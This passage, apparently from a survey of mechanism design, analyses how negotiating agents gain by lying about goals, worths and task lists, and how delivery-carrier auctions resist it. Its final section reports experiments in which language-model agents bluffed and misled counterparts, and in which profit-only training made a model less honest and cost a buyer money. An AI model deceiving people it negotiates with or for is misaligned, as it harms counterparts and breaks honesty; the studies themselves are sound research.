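| One-sided | the same, and a stack of two in slot 4 | the same, and the stack in slot 4 reversed | the same | 10, 2 | 8, 4 |
| Conflict | none | white on top of black in slot 2 | black on top of white in slot 1 | 2, 2 | impossible |

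In the cooperative encounter, two blocks have to swap places. An agent working alone has to move one of them out of the way first, but two agents can each lift a block at the same time and put it down where the other one was.

In the compromise encounter, each agent acting alone would put its block on top of the other's. Satisfying both agents requires a grey block as a base in each slot, which takes 8 operations. One agent holds the black block while the other moves everything else.

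A deal exists exactly when some plan achieves both goals, costs no more in total than the sum of the agents' worths, and has a cheaper role that costs no more than the smaller worth. With worths of 3 and 6, the compromise encounter meets these conditions, since the total cost is 8 and the cheaper role costs 2. The agents split the surplus of 1 equally. Agent 1 takes the cheaper role with probability 7/8, so its expected cost is 2.5 and agent 2's is 5.5. Each has a utility of 1/2, compared with 1 and 4 if they had been alone.

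Zlotkin and Rosenschein illustrate the one-sided encounter only with a diagram, so the blocks example in the third row is new. One agent needs 8 operations to reverse a stack, because it has to put both blocks down elsewhere and then bring them back. Two agents working together need only 2 each. If the goals are worth 10 and 6, each agent gets a utility of 2. Agent 1 would have had 0 alone, so it gains from the encounter, while agent 2 would have had 4 and loses.

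Some agents have no upper limit on the cost they would accept, which leaves the bargaining rules without a baseline. Zlotkin and Rosenschein address this with the "tidy" agent, which offers to do enough of the joint plan that the other agent's cost is no higher than it would have been alone. In the compromise encounter, each agent would offer to accept a cost of up to 8 − 2 = 6 and would end up with an expected cost of 4. Two tidy agents can always agree if some joint plan achieves both goals.

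### Deals for incompatible goals

Agents with incompatible goals can toss a coin to decide whose goal to achieve. If winning is worth w₁ − c₁ to agent 1 and w₂ − c₂ to agent 2, and agent 1 wins with probability p, the product of their utilities is p(1 − p)(w₁ − c₁)(w₂ − c₂). This product is largest at p = 1/2, regardless of how much each agent would gain by winning. A fair coin may be wasteful, because their total utility would be larger if the agent with more to gain always won. An agent will refuse the toss if the initial state already satisfies its goal.

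The agents can often do better by working together before or after the toss. In a semi-cooperative deal, they carry out a joint plan up to some intermediate state, toss the coin there, and let the winner continue alone. In a multi-plan deal, they agree on one joint plan for each agent's goal, then toss the coin to choose which plan to carry out together.

Suppose slots 2, 3 and 4 each hold a stack of two blocks. Both agents want the stack in slot 4 reversed. Agent 1 also wants slot 3 reversed and slot 2 left as it is, while agent 2 wants slot 2 reversed and slot 3 left as it is. Each agent's goal is worth 20 and costs 16 to achieve alone.

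| Agreement | Expected worth | Expected cost | Utility of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin, and the winner does everything | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Semi-cooperative: reverse slot 4 together, toss a coin, and the winner reverses its own slot alone | 10 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 4 |
| Multi-plan: toss a coin, then reverse slot 4 and the winner's slot together | 10 | 4 | 6 |

An agent alone in this world would have a utility of 20 − 16 = 4, so under the multi-plan deal each agent does better than it would alone, even though its opponent has an incompatible goal. The deal depends heavily on enforcement, because the loser has to spend 4 units on a result that is worth nothing to it. The published example of a semi-cooperative deal gives a utility of 4, but the correct value under Zlotkin and Rosenschein's own definition is 3, because the printed sum leaves out the loser's share of the joint work.

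A gamble can be better for both agents than a deal that achieves both their goals. One example combines five copies of the compromise encounter with two stacks that both agents want reversed. Each agent's stand-alone cost is 5 × 2 + 2 × 8 = 26, and its goal is also worth 26. A plan that achieves everything costs each agent 24 on average, for a utility of 2. If the agents instead reverse the two stacks together, at a cost of 4 per agent, and toss a coin for the rest, the winner incurs a further cost of 10. Each agent's expected utility is then 26/2 − 4 − 5 = 4. If each goal is worth w, the full plan gives w − 24 and the gamble gives w/2 − 9, so the gamble is better only when w is below 30.

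In both calculations, a partly achieved goal is worth nothing. *Compromise in negotiation* (1996) removes that assumption by applying multi-plan deals to worth-oriented domains, where the agents negotiate simultaneously over how far to satisfy each of them and which plan to use. Suppose that in the last example each agent values a correctly placed block at 4 and a reversed stack at 3, which still adds up to 26. Satisfying both agents in one of the five copies costs 8 and yields 8, so it gains nothing. Satisfying one of them costs 2 and yields 4. The best deal is therefore to reverse both stacks and place one block in each copy, which gains 4 + 10 = 14. If the agents choose by lot who gets the extra copy, each has a utility of 7.

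### Lying about a goal

In *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1991) found that lying can benefit an agent in a version of the blocks world. Their later article gives an example. The black block is in slot 1, the white block is in slot 2 and two grey blocks are in slot 3. Agent 1 wants the black block on a grey block that stands on the table in slot 2, and agent 2 wants the white block on a grey block that stands on the table in slot 1. Achieving either goal alone costs 8. A joint plan achieves both, with one role costing 2 and the other 6. Honest agents toss a coin for the roles, so each has an expected utility of 4.

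Agent 1 now claims that it only wants slot 3 to be empty and the black block to have nothing on top of it, which it could achieve alone at a cost of 4. The agents split the apparent saving of 4 + 8 − 8 = 4 equally, so agent 1 takes the role that costs 2 and agent 2 takes the role that costs 6. The final state is still the one agent 1 actually wanted. Agent 1's actual utility is 8 − 2 = 6, and agent 2's falls to 2.

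A postman agent that hides a letter has to deliver it itself, but here agent 2 unknowingly does the hidden work because its own goal requires the same arrangement of blocks. Zlotkin and Rosenschein regard this as the main difference from task-oriented domains, although hiding tasks can benefit an agent there too.

Agents can also gain by lying when their goals have nothing in common. Suppose two agents each want a different stack reversed and the other stack left alone. Each goal is worth 8 to its agent and would cost 8 to reach alone, and a multi-plan deal with a fair coin gives each agent a utility of 8/2 − 2 = 2. Agent 1 claims that it would also accept another arrangement, which it could reach alone for 6. Its goal now seems to be worth only 6, so the mechanism compensates by giving it a better chance in the toss. The article puts that chance at 4/7, which equalizes the apparent utilities,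 but a chance of 13/24 maximizes their product. At 13/24, Agent 1's actual utility is 8 × 13/24 − 2 = 2 1/3, which is still more than the 2 it would get by telling the truth.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein could not find a mechanism that makes agents honest about their goals. When worth depends on stand-alone cost, an agent sets its own bargaining baseline by declaring a goal. The other agent has no independent figure to compare it with, and the final state does not reveal a lie. Penalties work where lies are detected. Kraus (2001), in *Automated Negotiation and Decision Making in Multiagent Environments*, describes information servers that negotiate over where to store data. The servers first broadcast their private information, and the group punishes any server it catches lying, so it is in each server's interest to report truthfully.

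### Lying about what a goal is worth

If the goals are public and only their worths are private, everyone can work out both stand-alone costs and the cost of the joint plan. An agent can still understate how much its goal is worth to it. In the compromise encounter with worths of 3 and 6, agent 2 could declare 5.5 instead of 6, which would cut its expected cost from 5.5 to 5.25. But if it declared less than 5, there would be no deal.

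Zlotkin and Rosenschein propose two mechanisms, both of which begin with simultaneous declarations of worth.

- If both agents declare at least their stand-alone costs, they bargain as though the declarations were true.
- If only one does, that agent decides what happens. It can achieve its own goal alone or make the other a take-it-or-leave-it offer.
- If neither does, the strict mechanism ends the talks and nobody does anything. The tolerant mechanism lets the agents bargain anyway.

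In the encounter with roles of 2 and 6 and stand-alone costs of 8, suppose both goals are worth 20. If both agents declare a worth of 8, each has an expected cost of 4. An agent that declared 7 would let the other decide, and the other could offer it the role that costs 6. Declaring the true 20 would also raise its cost to 6, because an agent that seems to value its goal more has to do more of the work. The best declaration is the lowest that keeps the agent in the bargaining, which is usually its stand-alone cost. If both have to compromise, Zlotkin and Rosenschein recommend that each add half of the extra cost to its stand-alone cost. No agent should declare more than its goal is truly worth.

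In the nine situations compared, the strict mechanism is efficient in six and stable in eight, and the tolerant mechanism is efficient in seven and stable in seven.

| Situation | Strict | Tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Both gain by cooperating, but neither goal is worth achieving alone | stable, inefficient | efficient, unstable |
| One agent has to compromise, and its worth is too low | stable, inefficient | stable, inefficient |
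| Both have to compromise, and one can't make an equal concession | neither | neither |
| The other six | both | both |

The mechanisms differ only in the first row. Suppose each goal in the same encounter is worth 7, less than the 8 it costs an agent alone. Under the strict mechanism, both agents declare 7 and get nothing. Under the tolerant one, they share the work and get 3 each, but agent 1 could declare 3 instead, take the cheap role and get 5. If both tried this, their declarations would add up to 6, too little for a deal. The third row includes the compromise encounter with worths of 3 and 6. The recommended declarations of 3 and 4 add up to 7, but the plan costs 8, so the agents miss a deal that would have suited both. Zlotkin and Rosenschein conjecture that semi-cooperative or multi-plan deals would fix the last two failures.

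Their stability results also assume that a rational agent never overstates its worth, which is not always true. If both goals are worth 7, agent 1 could declare 8 under either mechanism. It would then have the right to decide and could offer agent 2 the role that costs 6. Agent 2 would get 1 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so it would accept, and agent 1 would get 5. The strict mechanism is therefore not stable in this case unless something prevents the exaggeration.

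Zlotkin and Rosenschein conclude that they have an incentive-compatible mechanism for unknown worths, but their own analysis of the two mechanisms contradicts this, since an agent with a worth of 20 does best by declaring 8. The understatement they recommend is stable in most situations if nobody exaggerates. In those situations, the revelation principle could produce an honest mechanism in which a program makes the understatement for each agent. The principle doesn't help with unknown goals, because Zlotkin and Rosenschein found no stable strategy for such a program to play.

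Pretending not to care is a kind of threat, since the agent implies that it will leave the work undone unless the other does more. Yair Weinberger and Rosenschein later studied passive threats, in which an agent threatens to withhold its action, in state-oriented domains. Such a threat would be powerful in this model because it assumes that agents keep their public commitments. If both goals were worth 7, an agent that committed first to doing only the cheap role would get 5 instead of 3. If both made the same commitment, neither would achieve its goal. Simultaneous declarations at least prevent either agent from committing first.

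### The guarantee in each classic domain

The guarantees below are for two agents, one of which is honest. For the task-oriented domains, "inventing" covers phantom and decoy tasks.

| Domain | What the agents can rely on |
|---|---|
| Delivery without return | no general guarantee |
| Postmen, any map | a penalty deters phantoms under all-or-nothing or mixed deals; hiding and decoys can pay |
| Postmen, map without loops | inventing never pays under all-or-nothing or mixed deals; hiding can |
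| Postmen, all places joined by equal roads | the same as on a map without loops |
| Postmen, star with the office at its centre | inventing never pays under any of the three kinds of deal; no lie pays if a coin toss decides only who does the shared tasks |
| Faxes | the same as on the star |
| Database queries | a penalty deters phantoms under all-or-nothing or mixed deals; hiding and decoys can pay |
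| Black and white holes | a penalty deters phantoms under all-or-nothing or mixed deals; no guarantee against hiding or decoys |
| Blocks world, with or without slots | none for goals; for worths, a stable understatement in most situations if nobody exaggerates |
| Delivery with limited warehouse space | the same as in the blocks world |
| Shared resource with limited capacity | the same as in the blocks world |
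| TileWorld, a worth-oriented domain where agents push tiles into holes | no general guarantee |

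## Payments, unequal agents and capacity limits

The guarantees for the postmen assume that agents are equally able, can carry any load, can swap jobs for free and know exactly what every list of jobs costs. Delivery companies, the closest real counterpart to the postmen, meet none of these assumptions. Unlike the postmen, they can also pay each other.

### Agents with different costs

Real firms have different vehicles, depots and wages, so Vidal's *Contract Net Task Allocation* defines the task allocation problem with a separate cost function for each agent. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's lotteries work badly in that setting. Suppose two agents each have a letter for the same house, and the trip costs 4 units for agent 1 and 10 for agent 2. The total saving is largest, at 10 units, if agent 1 always goes, but then agent 1 gains nothing. If agent 1 goes with probability p, the agents' utilities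 are 4(1 − p) and 10p, and their product is largest at p = 1/2. The agents therefore toss a fair coin, and the trip costs 7 units on average instead of 4.

When all agents have the same costs, the total cost is the same whoever does the work, so a lottery can divide the saving without reducing it. The proofs for all-or-nothing deals depend on this because they treat the total saving as fixed, so that a liar can gain only what the other agent loses. If the costs differ, the total saving depends on who wins the lottery, and none of the guarantees for these deals carries over automatically.

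A payment avoids the waste. Agent 1 makes the trip, agent 2 pays it 5, and each has a utility of 5. But payments give agents a motive for lying that the postmen did not have. If agent 2 claims that the trip would cost it only 6, the saving appears to be 6 and an equal split requires a payment of only 3. This lie, which would not have changed the coin toss, raises agent 2's utility to 7.

### Limited vans and costly handovers

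*The Prisoners' Dilemma in collaborative carriers' request selection* (Gansterer and Hartl, 2021) studies carriers whose vehicles have limited loads and working hours. If no vehicle has time to do everything, an all-or-nothing deal is impossible, and the agents have to use other deals, which protect less well against lying.

A load limit can cause problems even if vans can return for more. Suppose a van holds two parcels. The round trip to one house is 10, and the round trip to a second house, on a separate road, is 6. Each agent has a letter for the second house, and letters take up no room. Agent 1 also has three parcels for the first house and agent 2 has one, so their stand-alone costs are 26 and 16. A single van could deliver everything for 26, so honest agents get a utility of 8 each.

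Agent 1 now invents a fourth parcel for the first house. Its own cost stays at 26, because two trips are enough for four parcels, but the combined list needs three trips and appears to cost 36. Agent 1's chance of doing everything falls from 9/13 to 23/36, and its utility rises to about 9.39. Without the load limit, no decoy would help an agent on this map, because the map has no loops. The limit makes the costs non-concave, since a second parcel for the first house adds no cost, while a third adds 10.

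Sandholm, Larson and colleagues list communication costs and possible antitrust penalties among the reasons why firms may do better by not pooling their work, in *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees*. Carriers may also refuse to hand over an important customer's orders. This weakens the defence against phantom tasks, which depends on the chance that the other agent will ask for the job that doesn't exist. That is less likely when each firm keeps most of its own jobs.

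### Costs that nobody can compute exactly

Finding the shortest round trip on an arbitrary map is NP-hard, so companies use rules of thumb, and the resulting costs can break the requirement in a task-oriented domain that adding a task never lowers the cost. Suppose a straight road runs through the post office, with houses 1 and 4 units to the right and 1.5 units to the left. The shortest round trip is 11. A driver who always goes to the nearest unvisited house goes to 1, then back past the post office to the left-hand house, then to 4 and home, which takes 13. If the driver also has a letter for a house 2.5 units to the right, the same rule gives the order 1, 2.5, 4 and then the left-hand house, and the round trip falls to 11.

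A liar can exploit this. Suppose agent 1 has the three original letters and agent 2 has the letter for the house at 2.5, which costs it 5 to deliver. If both are honest, their computed costs are 13 and 5, and the combined cost is 11. Agent 1 delivers all the letters with probability 19/22, for an expected cost of 9.5. If it invents a decoy letter for agent 2's house, its declared cost drops to 11, its probability of delivering everything to 17/22 and its expected cost to 8.5. This map has no loops, so the decoy would not help if both agents computed their costs exactly.

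Sandholm and colleagues point out that planning for a larger group may also be so much harder that smaller groups do better on their own. If pooling isn't always best, the agents have to search for a good grouping. Sandholm and colleagues prove that guaranteeing a result within any fixed factor of the best requires examining at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ groupings for n agents, which is more than half a million for 20 agents.

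### The contract net

Another tradition of allocating work starts with auctions. Smith's *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980) described a way for computers to distribute tasks among themselves. A computer with a task announces it, computers that could do it send bids, and the first computer awards a contract to one of the bidders. The contractor can split the task and announce the parts in the same way. Smith designed the protocol for machines working on a common problem, so he did not need to guard against dishonest bids.

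The protocol doesn't specify how much to bid. Vidal suggests that each agent bid its marginal cost, which is the cost of its task list with the new task minus the cost without it. The owner should hand over a task when another agent's marginal cost is lower than what the owner would save.

Trading one task at a time can miss good deals. On the forked road, visiting one house costs 12 and visiting both costs 14. Suppose one agent has letters for both houses, and another has to go to the junction anyway, at a cost of 10. Handing over one letter saves the owner 2 and costs the other agent 2, so the trade gains nothing, but handing over both saves the owner 14 and costs the other agent 4.

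Sandholm (1993), in *An Implementation of the Contract Net Protocol Based on Marginal Cost Calculations*, therefore lets agents trade tasks in clusters. His system, TRACONET, connected the dispatch centres of different delivery companies, and he tested it on real data. Clusters make an auction more complicated, and Vetschera and Knyazev (2025), in *Does carrier collaboration require combinatorial auctions?*, ask whether carriers could price each request separately instead. They could on the forked road, because at a price of 5 per letter the owner wants to hand over both letters and the other agent wants to take both.

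If the winner receives the price it bid, agents have a reason to exaggerate their costs, as the telephone companies did, and the work may go to a more expensive agent.

### The Clarke tax

One solution is to charge agents amounts that their own declarations can't change. The Clarke tax, named after the economist Edward Clarke, does this and is one of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments. Eithan Ephrati and Rosenschein used the tax in the early 1990s to let a group of agents choose a joint plan without bargaining.

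1. Each agent declares what every possible plan would cost it.
2. The group adopts the plan with the lowest total cost.
3. Each agent pays a tax equal to the extra cost that the choice imposes on the others, compared with the plan that would suit them best.

In the example with trip costs of 4 and 10, the cheaper of the two plans sends agent 1. Agent 1 would have preferred agent 2 to go, at no cost to agent 1, so agent 2 pays a tax of 4. Agent 1 pays no tax, because the plan costs agent 2 nothing.

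Each agent in effect either makes the trip or pays the other's declared cost. Agent 2 can avoid its tax of 4 only by declaring less than 4, and then it would make a trip that costs it 10. Agent 1 can avoid the trip, which costs it 4, only by declaring more than 10, and then it would pay 10. An agent's declaration determines whether it travels or pays, but not how much it pays, so telling the truth is best whatever the other agent declares.

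The tax money has to leave the system. The trip saves 10 units in total, but the agents keep only 6 because agent 2 pays 4 to an outsider. If the agents shared the tax equally instead, agent 1 would get 2 back. It could then raise its refund to 4.5 by declaring a cost of 9, which would raise agent 2's tax to 9. A refund is safe only if an agent can't influence its own share, and such refunds don't generally add up to the amount collected. Zlotkin and Rosenschein regard the lost money as the price of stability and present their own mechanism, which uses lotteries instead of payments, as a way to avoid the loss.

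When agents have equal costs, the tax can take everything they save by cooperating. On the star map with round trips of 10, 4 and 2, suppose both agents have letters for the houses at 4 and 2. If they decide house by house, one agent walks 4 and the other pays 4, and the same happens with the house at 2. Each agent bears a cost of 6, the same as visiting both houses alone, and the 6 units they save together go to the outsider. This removes the motive to hide letters, but the agents gain nothing by cooperating. The coin toss over the shared houses described earlier also removes that motive, and it lets the agents keep the 6 units.

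The proof that the tax makes agents honest about what a job costs doesn't show that they will be honest about whether the job exists. Suppose a shop pays for every delivery on a list, giving each one to the lowest bidder at the second-lowest bid. If a carrier could add a fictitious delivery, bid 2 for it and face a rival bid of 5, it would collect 5 without delivering anything, even though every cost it declared was true. In the postmen's case, only the lists are private. A rule therefore needs separate proofs that it makes agents honest about costs and about tasks.

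According to *Coordination is Hard* by Karaenke, Bichler and Minner, VCG payments make truthful bidding a dominant strategy only if the auctioneer can find the best allocation exactly. If the solution is approximate, agents may be able to manipulate the result.

### Four properties that can't all hold

Under the VCG rule, money leaves the system when all the agents need the job done, but it has to come in from outside when the job belongs to one agent and another must be persuaded to take it. Suppose a delivery would cost its owner 10 and another carrier 4. The owner pays 4, the other carrier's cost, and the carrier receives 10, the owner's cost. Neither can change its own price by misreporting its cost, so neither has a reason to lie. But each gains 6 from a trade that saves only 6 in total, so somebody else has to supply the remaining 6.

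In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no cleverer rule removes this problem in general. No mechanism for trade between one buyer and one seller can have all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the trade takes place whenever it saves money.
- Honesty: each side does best by declaring its true cost, at least on average.
- Voluntary participation: neither side expects to lose by taking part, once it knows its own cost.
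- A balanced budget: no outsider has to put in money.

The theorem applies when the two sides trade a single indivisible item, care only about their expected money, and have private costs that are independent of each other. Their possible costs must also overlap, so that neither side can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile. If everyone knows that the owner's cost is between 8 and 10 and the carrier's is between 3 and 5, the ranges don't overlap, and a fixed price of 6 has all four properties.

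When the costs do overlap, and each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, efficient trade saves 1/6 on average. A voluntary mechanism that achieves this saving and keeps the agents honest requires an average subsidy of at least 1/6. Without a subsidy, the best available rule lets the carrier take the job only if its cost is at least 1/4 lower than the owner's. This rule achieves 27/32 of the possible saving, or about 84%.

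The theorem doesn't apply directly to the postmen, whose costs are public. In a subadditive domain, having one postman do everything is always efficient, so the postmen can find an efficient plan without learning anything from each other. Their private lists affect only how they share the saving.

### What honesty costs freight carriers

Freight companies can reduce their mileage by 20–30% when two or three cooperate, according to earlier studies cited in *Strategic Bidding in Decentralized Collaborative Vehicle Routing* (Los, Schulte and colleagues, 2022). Companies would rather not show their routes to competitors, so researchers have proposed auctions for exchanging delivery requests.

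*The cost of incentive compatibility in auction-based mechanisms for carrier collaboration* (Gansterer, Hartl and Vetschera, 2018) begins with a single delivery request. Its owner tells an auctioneer what the delivery would cost, and other carriers bid to take it over. If the lowest bid is below the owner's stated cost, the owner pays that bid and the winner receives the second-lowest bid. The auctioneer covers the difference from a fee that the owner pays to take part.

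The article describes this rule as incentive-compatible, but bidders can gain by lying. Suppose the owner's cost is 2 and the other carriers' costs are 3 and 5. Honest bids leave the request with its owner. If the carrier with a cost of 3 bids 1, it wins and receives 5. The auctioneer could prevent this by paying the winner no more than the owner's declared cost. This cap would also reduce the deficit and therefore the fee. With three carriers whose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the owner on average breaks even under the published rule and gains 1/12 with the cap.

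The deficit can be much larger when requests interact. In one of the article's examples, carrier 1 would save 62 by giving away a request, carrier 2 can take on a different request at a cost of 1, and carrier 3 would save 20 by taking carrier 1's request and giving carrier 2 the other one. The exchange saves 81. Under VCG payments, carrier 1 pays 30, carrier 2 receives 51 and carrier 3 receives 61, so the auctioneer is short by 82, more than the whole saving. No exchange is possible without carrier 3, so it gains the full 81 under the VCG rule, while carriers 1 and 2 also gain 32 and 50.

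To reduce the deficit, Gansterer and colleagues propose a "team bidder" rule, which sets a joint payment for carriers whose trades would fail together. In this example it balances the budget, but carrier 3 has to pay 21 for an exchange that saves it 20. The rule isn't incentive-compatible either, although the article claims it is. If carrier 3 declares a saving of 15 instead of 20, the same exchange takes place and its payment falls to 11. The article shows that a team can't change its total payment by lying, but a member can still change its own share.

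The article also tests both rules by simulation. Three carriers start with up to 15 requests each and offer 5 of them for trading. The depots are 200 units apart, and each carrier's customers lie within 150, 200 or 300 units of its depot, so a larger radius means more overlap between the carriers' areas. The auctioneer's loss is measured as a percentage of the carriers' initial profit, and the carriers pay equal shares of it as a fee.

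| Customer radius | VCG: auctioneer's loss | VCG: cases where a carrier loses after the fee | Team bidder: auctioneer's loss | Team bidder: cases where a carrier loses before the fee | Team bidder: cases where a carrier loses after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.5% | 52.5% | 0.4% | 5% | 5% |
| 200 | 4.9% | 42.5% | 2.6% | 20% | 35% |
| 300 | 7.5% | 35% | 2.3% | 30% | 35% |

Before the fee, VCG payments never leave a carrier worse off. The article reports 20 test cases per radius, so every percentage should be a multiple of 5, and 52.5% and 42.5% can't be right as described. The auctioneer's losses are small, but dividing them equally among the carriers hurts those that gained little. Gansterer and colleagues argue that occasional losses are acceptable if carriers join for many rounds and recover them later. That requires a carrier to commit before it knows its costs, which is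 a way around the impossibility theorem.

Other designs give up different properties. Xu, Huang and Cheng (2017), in *Truthful, Budget-Balanced Bundle Double Auctions for Carrier Collaboration*, achieve honesty, voluntary participation and a balanced budget for carriers that each need one truckload moved, but their auction approaches full efficiency only as the market grows. Zhang, Escribano Macias and colleagues (2023), in *Last-mile Collaboration*, propose an auction with voluntary participation and a balanced budget that saved up to 76% of costs in a simulation of inner London with 50 companies and 1,000 customers. Truden and Gansterer, in *Assessing second-price auctions for parcel exchanges in last-mile logistics*, study parcels that somebody has to deliver and accept a deficit to get honest cost reports. In their simulations, the VCG payments overpay carriers only moderately.

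### How much carriers gain by lying

Los and colleagues tested dishonest bidding on a larger scale. They used data from a Dutch transport platform to simulate 250 carriers with one to three vehicles each and 2,000 orders that arrive over time. The platform auctions each order as it comes in and may auction it again later. Between 10% and 100% of the carriers bid dishonestly, asking for 70% to 95% of their marginal cost.

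A carrier can profit by bidding below its own cost because the platform gives the winner a share of the saving from each trade. Suppose an order costs its current holder 10, a carrier could take it for 6, and a rival bids 5.8. If the carrier bids 5.5, it wins, and the platform calculates the saving as 10 − 5.5 = 4.5. With a 30% share of the saving, the carrier receives 5.5 + 0.3 × 4.5 = 6.85, a profit of 0.85. With a 10% share, it receives only 5.95 and loses 0.05.

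The simulations show the same pattern. When winners got 10% of the saving, underbidding became unprofitable when carriers asked for less than about 90% of their cost. With a 20% share, the threshold was about 80%, and with 30% or 40%, even the lowest bids tested were profitable. A small share discourages lying but also gives carriers little reason to join.

Los and colleagues expected second-price auctions to do better, but they did worse. Underbidding carriers earned more than honest ones in every setting. The proof that honesty is best in a second-price auction covers a single sale with no later consequences, whereas a carrier that takes an order at a loss may combine it with later orders or pass it on. When 80% or more of the carriers lied, their profits were clearly lower than if everyone had been honest. In some of the settings where the platform demanded twice the price it had to pay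 the winner, almost half of the orders found no carrier.

Gansterer and Hartl examined how carriers choose which requests to offer, a decision closer to hiding tasks. A carrier that holds a request back delivers it itself, as a postman does with a hidden letter. Honest cost bids don't settle this choice, because carriers make it before they bid. Under the agreed rule, carriers offer requests that are likely to suit the others, based on a shared map that shows only the number of pickups and deliveries in each area. A carrier that breaks the rule offers its least profitable requests and keeps the rest. The carriers divide the gains according to how much each contributed.

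| Customer radius | Everyone follows the rule | Only this carrier breaks it | Only this carrier follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 27 | 26 | 31 |
| 200 | 103 | 88 | 91 |
| 300 | 177 | 181 | 188 |

The numbers are one carrier's average profit from the exchange. Gansterer and Hartl conclude that carriers do best by following the rule whatever the others do. Their results only partly support this, because at a radius of 300 a carrier earns slightly more by breaking the rule when the others follow it. They also left out the case in which everyone breaks the rule, reasoning that it lowers the total profit. Without that case, we can't tell whether a carrier should follow the rule when the others don't.

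### Honest allocation without money

If payments are impossible, a rule can make little use of the costs that agents declare. Suppose again that a trip costs one agent 4 and another 10, and that a lottery decides who goes. Each agent prefers a smaller chance of going, whatever its true cost, so it will declare whichever number gives it the smallest chance. The two agents will be honest only if the rule ignores their declarations. If a fair coin decides, the average cost is 7 instead of the minimum of 4, and the ratio of the average to the minimum grows without limit as the higher cost rises relative to the lower.

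Researchers who study scheduling, where the agents are machines and the cost is running time, often assume that a machine that overstates its running time stays occupied for the time it declared. For example, a machine that declares ten minutes for a four-minute job is occupied for ten. This assumption makes a better rule possible. If the shorter declared time is s and the longer is t, the machine that declared s gets the job with probability 1 − s/(2t), and the other machine gets it with probability s/(2t).

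For costs of 4 and 10, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the expected total cost is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2. The higher-cost agent's expected cost is t × s/(2t) = s/2 = 2 for any declaration above 4, so exaggerating doesn't help. Declaring less would only increase its chance of getting the job. The lower-cost agent's expected cost is 3.2, which would rise to 4.8 if it declared 8 and had to bear that cost.

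The expected total is s × (3/2 − s/(2t)), so it is never more than one and a half times the minimum. No honest rule can guarantee a lower ratio. If both agents have a cost of 1, one of them must get the job with probability at least 1/2. That agent could declare t instead, so for honesty to be best, its probability of getting the job after declaring t, multiplied by t, must be at least 1/2. If its cost really is t and the other agent's is still 1, the expected total is then at least 1 + (t − 1)/(2t), which approaches 3/2 as t grows. The computer scientist Elias Koutsoupias proved that the corresponding limit for n agents is (n + 1)/2 times the minimum.

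The rule works well for a job that both agents need done, since each expects to bear less than the cost of doing it alone. If only one agent needs the job done, the other has no reason to enter the lottery unless it gets money or help with its own work in return. Running a separate lottery for each job also misses the savings from combining jobs.

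## Misreporting by language-model agents

In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's theory, each company's agent carries out exactly the strategy that its designers chose. Companies can now negotiate through language models instead, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. A company can train a model further and give it instructions, but it can't prove how the model will act, and the same instructions may produce different behaviour on different occasions. The theorems still identify the model's best declaration, but only experiments can show whether the model makes it. A model might overlook a beneficial lie or avoid it because its training discourages lying, and it might also lie when honesty would serve it better.

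Such negotiations already involve real goods. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a week in December 2025 when about seventy people let Claude, Anthropic's AI model, buy and sell for them. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000.

An agent can bluff about its preferences, for example by claiming that it can't sell for less than $3 when it would accept $2. It can also misreport its task list or break an agreement. The postmen theory covers only false task lists, because it assumes that everyone knows the costs and that agreements are enforceable. Most of the recent experiments are about bluffing or broken agreements.

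### Bluffing about preferences

Researchers studied bluffing before language models could negotiate. In *The Misrepresentation Game* (2016), Jonathan Gratch, Zahra Nazari and Emmanuel Johnson analysed how people, or programs that negotiate with people, can gain by lying while the deal looks fair to the other side. A simple way to do this is the "fixed-pie lie", in which the liar claims to want the same things as the other side.

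Suppose two people divide four apples and four pears. The first values an apple at 3 and a pear at 1, and the second values an apple at 1 and a pear at 3. If both are honest, each takes their favourite fruit and gets 12. If the first person claims to value apples at 1 and pears at 3, they can ask for all the apples and one pear. They then appear to get 7 and leave the second person 9, but they really get 13. Hiding a letter can also make an agent's gain look smaller than it is. When agent 1 hides its letter for y on the star map, each postman appears to gain 1 unit, but agent 1 gains 3.75.

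*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, May 2026) tested whether language models bluff. A buyer and a seller bargain over cheap goods such as a kilogram of rice, and each has a limit, the worst price it would accept. In each of up to six rounds, both name a price and send a message. They trade at the midpoint once the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each played both sides in 80 negotiations under each of four information conditions.

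One of the five models, GPT-5.2, also served as the judge and rated the agents' honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness. When only one agent knew both limits, that agent's average rating was between 1.0 and 1.3, which means that it usually misled the other without plainly lying. The informed agents still did worse, although game theory predicts that they would do better. Buyers that didn't know the seller's limit got 58% to 70% of the available gain from sellers that knew both, and sellers did about as well when only the buyer was informed. The uninformed agents opened with prices beyond the other side's limit in about two-thirds of negotiations, and the informed agents gave way. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that their agents could work out what the other side wanted but did not reliably use this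 to get better terms.

Training can make an agent better at bargaining and less honest. Miceli-Barone and his co-authors trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with its own profit as the only reward. Its honesty rating fell by 0.35 when they trained it as a buyer and by up to 0.72 when they trained it as a seller. One trained seller pushed the average price above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money. A company that trains its agent only on results may therefore make it less honest without intending to.

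*PieArena* (2026), a test of models in realistic negotiations, gives some evidence that lying helps an agent get a larger share of the gains. Across 3,270 runs, telling one more lie per message than the other side was associated with a share about 3.2 percentage points larger. The typical gap was 0.575 lies per message, which corresponds to about 1.9 points. This is a correlation, so some other difference between the agents may explain part of it.

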